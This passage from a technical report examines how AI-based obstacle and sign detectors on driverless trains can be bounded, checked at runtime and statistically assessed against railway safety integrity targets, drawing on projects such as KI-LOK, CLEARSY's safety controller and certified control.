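| The detector overlooks a tree 500 m ahead | All of the above | ATP accepts the message and permits 115 km/h |

In the last case, all the conventional equipment has worked correctly. If the detector only recognises the tree at 300 metres, the train travels another 64 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the tree at about 95 km/h.

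The time stamp has a similar weakness if the wrong device supplies it. Suppose the camera freezes and the detector keeps analysing the same picture. If the detector stamps each message with the current time, ATP will accept the messages as current even though the train passed the scene long ago. The camera therefore has to supply the time of each image, and the designers need evidence that it cannot attach a new time to an old picture.

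Real detectors may have a range much shorter than 800 metres. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers et al., 2026) describes a GoA 4 trial with a passenger train in the Netherlands. In stationary tests in a shunting yard, in daylight and good visibility, the perception system detected people at 50 to 70 metres. With the braking rate and reaction time used above, a train could stop within that distance only if it were travelling no faster than about 25 to 31 km/h, while the speed limit on the trial line is 125 km/h.

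The Dutch system treated a loss of perception as dangerous. When the perception system reported a fault, the train applied its full service brake and could not move again until conditions recovered. This confirmed the response to a reported fault, which is easier to handle than an obstacle the system fails to detect.

### What separation secures and what it leaves open

A well-designed boundary keeps the existing SIL evidence valid for the conventional functions. The ATP still enforces speed limits and the end of the permitted path, whatever the network does. Its supplier can assess it under current standards. The detector's supplier can retrain the network without changing the ATP's software, as long as the interface stays the same. The retrained network still needs its own safety evidence, because it may recognise cars better but pedestrians worse.

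Separation also lets the assessor concentrate on how often the neural network reports a clear track when there is an obstacle within the stated distance, rather than consider every way the network might disrupt a train. Work on the boundary cannot establish how often this happens.

A runtime checker can catch some errors by using conventional software to test each AI output before use. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) uses one on a shunting train whose AI recognises trackside signs. The checker can confirm a sign that the AI has reported, but the project needs other measures for signs the AI has missed. This limitation matters for a lookout because missing an object is the dangerous error.

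### When the AI takes over a safety duty unnoticed

The boundary can be sound at approval and fail later because people change what they use the AI for. This change is easy to overlook when trains start running without a driver in the cab. Tagiew and Balaji note that a technical system replaces only a limited set of the driver's cognitive functions. Haxthausen and colleagues give the example of a driver who hears a rail break, a warning that even a perfect visual obstacle detector would not replace.

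Existing rules also assume that a driver will use judgement, for example when responding to the passenger alarm, which Foreste and Viacava discuss. Under current guidance, the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm within 10 seconds, but the driver can override the brake and continue. Without a driver, the alarm might go to a control centre that the train cannot always reach by radio, and automatic braking could stop a burning train in a tunnel. If a designer later adds a neural network to detect smoke in passenger camera footage and uses its output to decide whether the train should keep going, the network performs a safety function, even if its original purpose was to help maintenance staff.

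A small change in the safety analysis can also shift a safety duty onto the AI. Foreste and Viacava record a suggestion that a microphone in the perception system could confirm that the horn works. This might replace the daily horn test and reduce the demands on the train's own horn monitoring. If the perception system used a neural network to recognise the sound, the safety case would depend on that network. Their analysis did not cover perception, so another team would have had to notice this dependence.

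Teams can look for such changes by repeating the risk analysis, first with the AI's output missing and then with it wrong. If either case pushes a hazard above its tolerable rate, the AI performs a safety function and needs a matching safety target. Teams should redo both analyses whenever the railway raises a speed limit, removes a staff member or drops a manual check.

### Reliance on "advisory" systems

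An advisory detector, which only warns the driver, may need no SIL, because in theory a missed obstacle leaves the railway no less safe than it was without the detector. But a driver who has heard a correct warning before every obstacle for two years may start to look up only when the warning sounds, and could then miss an obstacle that the detector misses.

Conventional warning equipment has the same weakness. On 19 September 1997, a passenger train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train's Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab at cautionary and red signals, was switched off after a fault. The driver was still responsible for reading the signals, but he missed two cautionary ones before the red. This shows that a railway cannot assume a driver will perform as well without a familiar warning as with it, although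 one accident cannot show how drivers will respond to an AI detector.

The risk analysis for an advisory detector should therefore assume the attention level of drivers who are used to the system, which may be lower than that of drivers who have never used it. Simulator tests could measure the difference by withholding the warning for some obstacles after drivers have used the detector for several weeks. If the drivers miss more obstacles than they did before using the detector, its misses add to the risk, and the supplier can no longer assume that adding it is harmless.

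### False alarms and the off switch

False alarms put pressure on staff to ignore the detector or switch it off. Suppose a detector analyses one image per second and raises a false alarm in one image out of 10,000. A train that runs 5,000 hours a year would have 1,800 false alarms a year. If the train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, it would have one real alarm every two years, so staff would hear about 3,600 false alarms for each real one.

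In the Dutch trial, Braakman and colleagues found that most false detections were overly cautious. They mainly involved people standing behind the platform safety line and trains on adjacent tracks in curves. Both situations are routine on a busy railway. An operator might respond to the false detections by disabling detection at stations, where people are most likely to be near the track.

Treating a missing message from the detector as danger increases this pressure, because a failed detector then stops the train and blocks the line. Staff will need an override to move the train, and its design is part of the boundary. A switch that sends ATP a constant "clear" message would restore normal speed with nobody watching the track. A safer override makes a driver on board or a remote operator with a suitable view responsible for watching the track, and ATP limits the train to a speed at which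 that person can stop it within the distance they can see. The system should also record each use so that the railway can tell if staff are using the override routinely instead of only in emergencies.

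## Checking the AI's output during operation

A runtime checker tests the content of the AI's messages, which format and freshness checks cannot do. It is a small conventional program that engineers can develop to the required SIL, and it accepts or rejects each message before the train acts on it. If the checker catches every dangerous error, the safety case does not have to rely on the neural network. Otherwise, the network must still meet a safety target for the dangerous errors the checker misses.

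### The safety bag

EN 50716 already describes the safety bag (section D.47), a monitor that runs on a separate computer and follows a different specification from the main program. It only has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, not that they are correct. When the main computer is about to enter a dangerous state, either it or the safety bag returns the system to a safe state. ATP supervises ATO in much the same way, since it does not judge whether ATO is driving efficiently.

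CENELEC recommends the safety bag for SIL 1 to SIL 4 but does not include it in any of the approved combinations for software architecture. A safety bag alone is therefore not enough to justify an architecture.

A safety bag also needs an independent way to determine what is safe. ATP has its own speed measurement, but a checker for an obstacle detector would have to determine whether the track is clear, which is the problem the network is there to solve.

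### Making the AI supply evidence

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose a way around this problem for self-driving cars. They argue that a conventional checker with its own simplified perception cannot be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless interventions and catching nearly every danger. For example, a checker that ignores snowflakes by braking only when a tenth of the lidar points are close to the car could miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view. A more cautious checker would brake for snowflakes. Software that can distinguish snow from motorcycles may be too complex to verify.

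In certified control, the AI must send the checker a certificate that contains its proposed action, the sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the AI can select among them but cannot invent any. This takes advantage of the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

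To show that the road ahead is clear, the AI selects lidar points. Each point is evidence of empty space, because the laser beam travelled to the point of reflection without hitting anything on the way. The checker then applies three rules:

- Every point must be at least one stopping distance away.
- The points must extend across the full width and height of the car's path.
- The gaps between neighbouring points must not exceed a set limit.

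If all three hold, no object that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, because at least one beam would have hit it. The AI may omit points that it classifies as snowflakes, but it cannot omit a large obstacle undetected, because the missing points would leave a gap larger than permitted.

Jackson and colleagues tested a certificate checker on a model car at one-tenth scale. When they dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the checker accepted the certificates. They then altered the AI's software so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificates, and the researchers proved by hand that the checker's code met its specification. They did not measure error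 rates.

The guarantee covers only objects above a certain size in both height and width, so a tall, thin pole could go unnoticed. The checker also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape.

The size limit is more serious at the distances trains need to stop. If a scanner's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between neighbouring beams is about 17 cm at 100 metres. At 607 metres, the stopping distance from 100 km/h in the earlier example, the gap is about 1.06 metres, and a person could stand in it. On straight, level track, the upper beams may also point only at sky. A beam that returns no reflection provides no evidence, so the checker might reject a certificate even when the line is empty.

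### KI-LOK: a model that assumes correct perception

KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from April 2021 to September 2024, applied certified control to trains. Its main case was a locomotive that drives itself through a shunting yard. A neural network recognises signals and obstacles, and conventional software determines whether the locomotive moves.

The project's researchers in Düsseldorf first modelled the yard, the network's possible outputs and the conventional software in the B method, which Matra had used for Paris metro line 14. They treated the network as a black box that could recognise an object correctly, misidentify it or miss it. They then used model checking, in which a program examines every state the model can reach.

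In their team's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) describe trying to verify that a train never enters a dangerous situation if it moves only after correctly recognising all signals, points, obstacles and the course of the track. They could verify this only for reduced versions of the model, for instance with known signal positions, because the full model had too many states.

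The result is useful evidence about the conventional software, but it doesn't show how often the network is right. The team also concluded that nobody can describe correct obstacle detection mathematically, so it chose a simpler task for its checker, recognizing shunting signs.

### KI-LOK: a checker for three signs

The checker handles three German signs that each show two half-discs, at an angle that differs from sign to sign. One sign means stop, and the other two permit the train to pass. The network sends the checker the image, the type of sign and a box around the sign. The checker cuts out the box, converts it to grey, and looks for two separate shapes of similar area and orientation. In the prototype, their angle must be within 18 degrees of the expected one, which is 0 degrees for the stop sign and 45 or 90 for the others.

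The first version of *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) used 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs. Because there were no suitable public images, the researchers made their own by pasting altered pictures of signs onto views from a driver's cab. They added noise and blur and changed the brightness, partly to provoke errors. Three networks of different sizes together made 14,086 wrong detections, and the checker let through five of them.

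The 2025 version of *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* used a new set of 45,472 images containing 74,935 signs:

| Network size (parameters) | Wrong detections: without → with checker | Correct detections: without → with checker | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 18.9% |
| 11.2 million | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 18.8% |
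| 25.9 million | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9.1% |

The checker removed all but two of 30,619 wrong detections, taking about 0.7 milliseconds for each. But it also rejected between a tenth and a fifth of the correct ones. With the smallest network, the check lowered the share of all signs that the system correctly reported from 54% to 44%. The paper gives a recall of 66% for this case. That figure matches a calculation that counts a sign as missed only if the network detected nothing, and so leaves out the correct detections that the checker rejected.

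Two errors in 30,619 is not a failure rate for real traffic, because the researchers made the test signs from a small number of base pictures and the checker's rules fit those signs closely. One wrongly accepted image met every rule, and the researchers say a tolerance below 8 degrees would have excluded it. A tighter tolerance would probably also reject more real signs photographed at an angle.

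The researchers suggest using a map of sign positions so that the train can stop if the network does not detect a sign where the map shows one.

### KI-LOK: when the checker made the train less safe

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that combined the B model, a real network and the real checker. At each step, the program chose a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals in the model. The network analysed the image, and the checker accepted or rejected the result. The model then either moved the train, with a probability of 75%, or changed something in the yard, such as a signal.

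The researchers ran each of six combinations 500 times. In half of them, the train had a map of signal positions. It ignored detections anywhere else and stopped if it recognised no signal at a known position.

| Map of signals | Outputs the checker tested | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Permission signals only | 100% | 6.1 |
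| No | All signals | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | None | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | Permission signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Yes | All signals | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are misleading because the network soon reported a stop signal that was not there, so the train never got far enough to be in danger. When the checker removed these false stop signals, the train could move, but more than a third of the runs became dangerous.

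With the map in use, adding the checker for all signals raised the number of dangerous runs from 86 to 185. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that first permitted the train to proceed and then changed back to stop. The network correctly reported the change, but the checker rejected the report. The map did not help, because the train had already recognised a signal at that position. The train then passed the stop signal.

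The checker treated both kinds of detection alike, although only a false permission is dangerous. When it tested only permission signals, there were 98 dangerous runs, and the difference from 86 could be due to chance. A checker should therefore be able to block an output that lets the train proceed, but not one that tells it to stop.

The percentages are a poor guide to a real yard, since the network was weak and the signals changed unusually often. Still, the simulation revealed a fault that the separate test of the checker could not have. Some rejected stop signs led to a train passing a stop signal, whereas the separate test had counted such rejections as lost performance.

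The train travelled further and more safely with the map alone than with the map and the checker. In the final report, Leuschel and colleagues present the combination more favourably, stressing that the train travelled much further with both than with neither. They also tried a checker for a network that marks the rails in an image. This checker calculates the direction of the curve ahead so that other software can compare it with the network's answer, but they give no error rates for it. They see little promise in extending the sign checker to other types of signs and objects.

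### CLEARSY: checking the rails

In work for the International Union of Railways (UIC), CLEARSY, the French company behind the B tool, has applied the same principle to finding a clear track. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this work as part of a three-year project on new ways to demonstrate safety, which began in late 2022. CLEARSY sells custom safety systems, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

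Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presented the proof of concept for UIC. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network receives an image from a front camera and marks the path of the track.
2. The checker, which CLEARSY calls a safety controller, receives this path and an image from a second front camera.
3. It searches the second image for the edges of rails, but only along the lines that the network has marked.
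4. It tests whether the two lines could be rails 1,435 mm apart, the standard gauge. They must stay parallel, even in a curve, and their turns and slopes must be possible for a railway.
5. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path and sends this to the train as the free distance. If the path fails a test, the distance is zero.

The team trained the network from scratch on 650 images from a train simulator game. On its own, the network reached an accuracy of about 90%, which Henon says a larger and more balanced training set could improve. Henon does not report how often the controller accepted wrong paths or rejected correct ones, although the safety argument depends on the controller.

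That argument starts from the requirement that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. CLEARSY divides this into smaller claims: a validated path really is a free track, the distance formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, and the computer runs the code safely. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how the B method and a safety-grade computer can support the claims about the software and hardware. Lecomte calls this ongoing work and does not address full certification.

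The distance measurement also needs more work. Henon acknowledges that it is inaccurate because the cameras have no zoom. For example, in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, the rails are about 24 pixels apart at 100 metres but only four at 600 metres. A one-pixel error at 600 metres changes the estimate to about 480 or 800 metres. To ensure it never overstates the distance, the controller would have to report the lower figure.

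### Do two visible rails mean a clear track?

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the controller. This requires every validated path to be free of obstacles. Henon argues that this condition holds because only a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train.

This holds for obstacles that cover a rail, which are also the ones most likely to kill passengers. A landslide, a fallen tree or a car across the track would interrupt at least one of the lines, and the controller would end the free distance there.

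But an object between the rails can leave both of them visible. Suppose a camera is mounted 2.5 metres above the middle of the track. If h is the height of the camera and H the height of a centred object, the object hides neither rail as long as it is no wider than:

1.435 m × (h − H) ÷ h

For an object half a metre high, the limit is about 1.15 metres. A large rock or a person lying between the rails could therefore leave both lines intact.

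A standing person 1.7 metres tall hides part of the rails only if they are more than 46 cm wide. If someone 50 cm wide stands 100 metres ahead, the gap in the rails appears at about 287 metres, so the controller could report more than 280 metres of free track. The network might end its path at the person instead, but then safety would depend on the network after all.

The controller also receives no evidence about a person standing outside the rails but close enough for the train to hit. A path along the neighbouring track could also pass every geometric test, and Henon notes that multiple tracks need further attention.

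CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) says the method has been successfully applied to detecting that a track is free of obstacles. The published rules support only the narrower claim that the rails are visible and correctly spaced. To detect people, the controller would have to examine the space between and beside the rails and tell a person from ballast, shadows and weeds, which conventional software does poorly.

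### Shared inputs and trusted sensors

A checker may use the same faulty input as the network. In KI-LOK, both used the same image. If the camera froze while it showed a permission sign, the network would recognise the sign and the checker would confirm it, even if the real signal had since changed to stop.

CLEARSY's second camera protects against some faults. Henon says the two paths match only if both cameras work and point in consistent directions, so comparing them should reveal a single broken or displaced camera. Fog or low sun can blind both cameras at once, but the controller should then find no rails and report a distance of zero. A shared fault is more dangerous if the images still look believable, for example if one recording unit sends old images to both computers.

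Certified control still requires trust in the sensors, and Jackson and colleagues had not yet added signatures to their prototype. In timing tests, a scheme based on a shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and verify 100 lidar points, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But a signature proves only that a reading came from the scanner, so a scanner that measures every distance 10% too long would still produce readings with valid signatures.

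A supplier that claims SIL 4 for the check therefore needs evidence to the same standard for the sensor's measurements, alignment and timestamps. Commercial cameras and lidar scanners rarely come with such evidence. A second sensor of a different type can help if the two do not fail under the same conditions.

### The cost of rejecting correct answers

A stricter checker lets fewer errors through but stops more trains unnecessarily. If it tests ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it produces 360 false rejections an hour, too many for the train to brake for each one.

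The designer could require three rejections in a row before the train brakes. The two extra images would take 0.2 seconds, in which a train at 100 km/h covers less than 6 metres. If wrong rejections were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours. But they tend to come in groups, because their cause stays in view. Snow on the rails could make CLEARSY's controller reject every image for several kilometres, and a short delay would not prevent the train from braking.

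Waiting also weakens the check, because the train keeps using an answer that the checker has rejected. Jackson and colleagues suggest a related improvement: having the checker gather evidence over successive images, since a rail hidden in one may be visible in the next. The designer would then have to show how long old evidence remains valid, because a person can step onto the track between two images.

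Slowing the train instead of stopping it could reduce needless stops, which would also reduce the pressure on staff to switch the system off. If the checker can confirm only the first 100 metres, the train could slow to a speed at which it can stop within that distance, about 38 km/h with the braking rate and reaction time used earlier. The railway would have to decide whether it could run a timetable with such slow sections.

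### Where an independent check exists

How much a checker can contribute depends on whether a simple rule separates safe answers from dangerous ones.

| Task of the AI | Independent check | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the train's speed | ATP, in regular service | None for excessive speed, as long as ATP uses its own data |
| Recognising a permission sign | Shape and angle of the markings, tested on generated images | Missed signs, unless the train has a map of their positions |
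| Finding the rails | Edges, spacing and curvature, in a proof of concept without error rates | A well-formed path along the wrong track |
| Ruling out obstacles that cover a rail | The same rail check | Wrong distances; objects that leave both rails visible |
| Ruling out people at low speed | Dense lidar points, tested on a model car | Thin or very small objects |
| Ruling out people at main-line speed | None demonstrated | All people that the network misses |

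The lidar check is the most promising of these for a lookout, because it treats space as occupied until the AI has shown that it is empty. At 25 km/h, a train needs about 48 metres to stop. Beams 0.1 degrees apart are about 8 cm apart at that distance, so a person could not fit between them. The check would suit shunting and slow movements into a depot, although the supplier would still have to deal with weeds, drifting litter and beams that return no reflection.

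At main-line speeds, none of these checks would reliably catch the mistake if the detector reported "clear" while someone was standing on the track, so the supplier has to show how rarely the detector itself makes that mistake.

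## Estimating how often the AI function fails dangerously

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare accuracies of 80 to 99% with the SIL bands. These accuracies are shares of test cases, so they must be converted into hourly rates before they can be compared with a THR. How far a detector falls short of the THR depends on how often trains meet obstacles, how many images the detector receives of each one, and whether it tends to miss an obstacle in all of those images or only in a few.

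Accuracy also counts missed events and false alarms together. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean accuracy of 99.6% for a neural network that detects when a train has driven over something, but that figure alone does not show how many of the errors were missed events. If only one test case in 100 contained a real event, a detector that never reported anything would be 99% accurate. A safety target needs to be based on the share of real events that the detector misses.

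### From images to hours

The conversion has two factors:

dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × probability of missing a whole encounter

Suppose a detector can detect an obstacle 800 metres ahead and the train needs 607 metres to stop from 100 km/h, as in the earlier example. The train can stop in time only if the detector finds the obstacle within the first 193 metres of the approach, which take about 7 seconds. At ten images a second, the detector has about 70 images in which to find it.

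Suppose that a detector misses 4% of obstacles in tests on single images, and that it receives 70 images of a person on the track. The images show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so a network that misses the person in the first image will probably miss them in the second. The probability of missing the person in all 70 images is therefore far higher than the 0.04⁷⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁸, that would apply if each image were an independent trial. In the worst case, the network never recognises 4% of obstacles and always recognises the rest, so the probability remains 4%.

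The table assumes one encounter in 10,000 hours. All three rows are consistent with the same test result of 4% per image.

| What causes the 4% | Encounters missed | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses every obstacle in 4% of its images, independently | Practically none | Practically 0 |
| It misses 1% of obstacles in every image, and the others in about 3% of images | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
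| It misses 4% of obstacles in every image, and the others never | 4% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

A tester therefore has to group the images by encounter and count the encounters without a timely detection. Detections in images taken from closer than 607 metres should not count as successes. The obstacle is easier to detect at that range because it looks larger, but the train can no longer stop in time.

### How long a test has to be

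The most direct way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the system and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the test must run without a dangerous failure for long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing, which gives T ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

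| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours without a failure | One train running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |

A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 60 years to accumulate the 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours needed to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

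By the same reasoning, demonstrating a target set per encounter takes about 3 ÷ p encounters without a miss, where p is the tolerable probability of a miss in any one encounter. The illustrative target of one miss in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters, or 4,700 if the detector misses one of them. The safe.trAIn project's 1% target takes about 300.

These numbers are far more manageable only if the tester can stage the encounters, using dummies, actors, recorded scenes or simulation. At one obstacle in 10,000 hours, waiting for 3,000 encounters would take 3 × 10⁷ hours, as long as before. However, staged tests cover only the situations the tester chooses. If the tester forgets people in wheelchairs, a perfect score is no evidence of how well the detector recognises them.

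Staged encounters are also seldom independent. *RailGoerl24* (2025) is a dataset from a rail test centre in Görlitz, made with the help of amateur actors. Such data is valuable, but an actor who crosses the track 100 times in the same clothes does not provide 100 independent encounters. The same applies to successive images. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

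Here n is the number of images, m the number of images per encounter, and ρ the correlation between errors within one encounter. With 3,000 images, 100 per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of images is 59. If the detector makes no mistakes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 20. A tester who wrongly treated each image as a separate encounter would claim 1 in 1,000.

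A failure rate measured before retraining no longer applies afterwards, because the new weights make a new detector with new mistakes. The supplier can quickly test the new version on the old recordings. But each time the developers see the results and adjust the network, they fit it a little more closely to those recordings, and the score becomes a less reliable guide to how often the detector will fail in service. A supplier that plans regular updates therefore needs a reserve of test data that the developers never see.

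### Measuring the errors of one network

In the second and third parts of their report, Peleska and colleagues work out how to estimate the probability that a trained network misses an obstacle, and how certain the estimate is. They start with plain counting. If the network misses a share p̂ of n independently chosen obstacle images, the true probability is, with the chosen confidence, no higher than:

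p̂ + 1 ÷ (2n) + z × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) ÷ n)

The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 3.09 for 99.9%. With a measured miss rate of 4% and a permitted uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, the test needs 367,702 images, which is a large but feasible number. It is much smaller than the numbers in the hourly table because the test only has to confirm a rate of about 4%. Peleska and colleagues do not believe that current training methods can guarantee a rate below 1%, and they rely on redundancy for the rest of the risk reduction.

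They see the main weakness of plain counting in its assumption that test images are "independently chosen". People choose test images by human categories, such as cars, trees and pedestrians. A network may use quite different categories, so a set of images that looks varied to a person may exercise only part of the network.

Their preferred method therefore divides the images according to how the network classifies them. A classification cluster is a set of images that have the same correct content and that the network classifies the same way. For example, one cluster might contain all images of a car that the network classifies as a car, and another all images of a car that it classifies as clear track. Two images in a cluster belong to the same equivalence class if a continuous path of images connects them along which the network's classification never changes. The method calculates these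 classes from the mathematical functions that link the network's layers.

The probability of a dangerous miss is then approximately:

p ≈ (sum of the probabilities of all known classes of missed obstacles) + p\*

The term p\* is the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found yet. The calculation cautiously treats all such images as misses. To estimate the terms, the tester draws random images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once, and counts the misses in each batch. The variation between batches gives an upper confidence limit for p.

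A worked example assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes for each combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and another 165 of false alarms. If misses and false alarms each make up 2% of all images, a random image has a probability of about 0.00012 of falling into any particular class. By the standard formula for such problems, it would take about 53,000 random images on average to hit all 330 classes at least once.

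This addresses a gap that CENELEC identified, which is that testers cannot tell which parts of a network their tests have exercised. But the values in the example are fictitious, because no public dataset of real railway obstacles existed when Peleska and colleagues wrote in 2023. The estimate of p\* still depends on where the images come from. If the database contains no images of people lying between the rails, random sampling from it cannot show how the network classifies them.

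### How six weak channels are supposed to reach SIL 3

A detector that misses 4% of obstacles falls far short of any SIL target on a line where obstacles are common. Gleirscher and colleagues calculate how a GoA 4 freight train could still meet a target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour with cameras alone.

The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, wiring and power supply. One channel uses a neural network. The other preferably uses conventional image processing, but could use a second network with different training. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter passes on the shorter distance. If the channels disagree for some time, the voter also reports a fault.

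The analysis begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes. The event here is a "no obstacle" message when there is an obstacle. It occurs if the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or if both channels fail at the same time. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to SIL 4 has removed systematic faults from the voter, the sensors and the links. The remaining causes are random hardware faults and errors by the two image classifiers.

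Next, they describe the module as a Markov chain, a model made up of states and the rates at which the system moves between them. In each cycle, both channels sense, interpret and transmit, and then the voter decides. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the chain is to end in a state where the module has missed the obstacle without raising a fault. The analysis is parametric, so the two classifiers' error probabilities remain symbols and the result is a formula into which a railway can insert its own values. One term, the product of the two error probabilities, dominates the formula, while sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result.

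The example uses these inputs:

- Each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04. Published results suggested that neither kind of channel could get below 0.02.
- The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice in 24 hours.
- All channels fail independently.

One module then misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. To reach the target, the design combines three modules with another voter, which brakes the train unless all three classify the track as clear. The first and third rows of this table give results for smaller designs, calculated by the same method.

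| Design | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules (four channels) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules (six channels) | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, but their inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which Peleska and colleagues use in the later report. The error does not affect the final result, which is almost 300 times better than the target.

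Some of the assumptions are cautious. The calculation assumes two obstacles or spells of bad visibility a day, far more than the Serbian drivers' reports suggest, with about one close call with a person in 4,800 hours. At one encounter in 10,000 hours, a single module would already come close to the target, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The calculation also treats each encounter as one decision, although the detector gets many images of the same obstacle. This is cautious as long as 4% is the miss rate at distances where the train can still stop.

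The design is prone to false alarms because the train stops if any one channel wrongly reports an obstacle. If each of the six channels did so in 2% of images of empty track, independently of the others, at least one would raise a false alarm in 11% of images. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every second. Filtering over several images would reduce false alarms but delay real detections.

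Peleska and colleagues suggest that better-trained channels would allow the train to continue if two of the three modules agree. With the present inputs, that arrangement would miss about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour. Each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 4% to about 2.5% to meet the target.

### When channels miss the same obstacle

The whole gain from redundancy depends on the third assumption. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of obstacles. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of encounters. If a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects both, the probability is:

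β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

If the two channels share a tenth of their misses, the pair fails about 11 times as often as multiplying their miss rates suggests. Nearly all of these failures come from causes common to both channels, so improving either channel on other kinds of obstacle would barely reduce the pair's failure rate.

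The six-channel design is even more sensitive to misses shared by all channels. With two encounters a day, it meets the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if all six channels miss the same obstacle in at most about 1.2 in a million encounters. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so at most about one in 33,000 of its misses may be shared by all six. If 1% were shared, the hourly rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 300 times the target.

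Gleirscher and colleagues propose two defences against this problem. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind all the cameras at once, but the sensors can detect this, for example when successive images contain no recognisable shapes, and the train then stops. For the classifiers, an existing algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's output, and a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, shows whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Peleska and colleagues illustrate unrelated sets with a car on the track that one channel recognises by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

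The test is useful for finding channels that work alike, but it cannot establish that channels fail independently. Two channels can rely on different parts of a car and still both miss it at dusk, when the wheels and the grille are equally hard to see. Misses can coincide just because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. Suppose nine encounters in ten are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1% per channel, and one in ten is hard, with a miss rate of 9.1%. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Even if the two are perfectly independent within each group, both miss the same obstacle in 0.083% of encounters, eight times the product of their averages. A chi-squared test on pixels would not reveal this, and finding no association is in any case weak evidence that fewer than one miss in 33,000 is shared.

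Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different people had found the same parts of the task difficult.

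### Measured overlap between detectors

Recent measurements on neural networks support the same conclusion. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested several detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted the errors they shared, object by object. The last column below gives a rough estimate, calculated from these results, of how much the errors would overlap if the detectors failed independently.

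| Detectors | Errors shared by all | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% | – |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 15.6% | About 4% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, with different architectures | 9.6% | About 3% |
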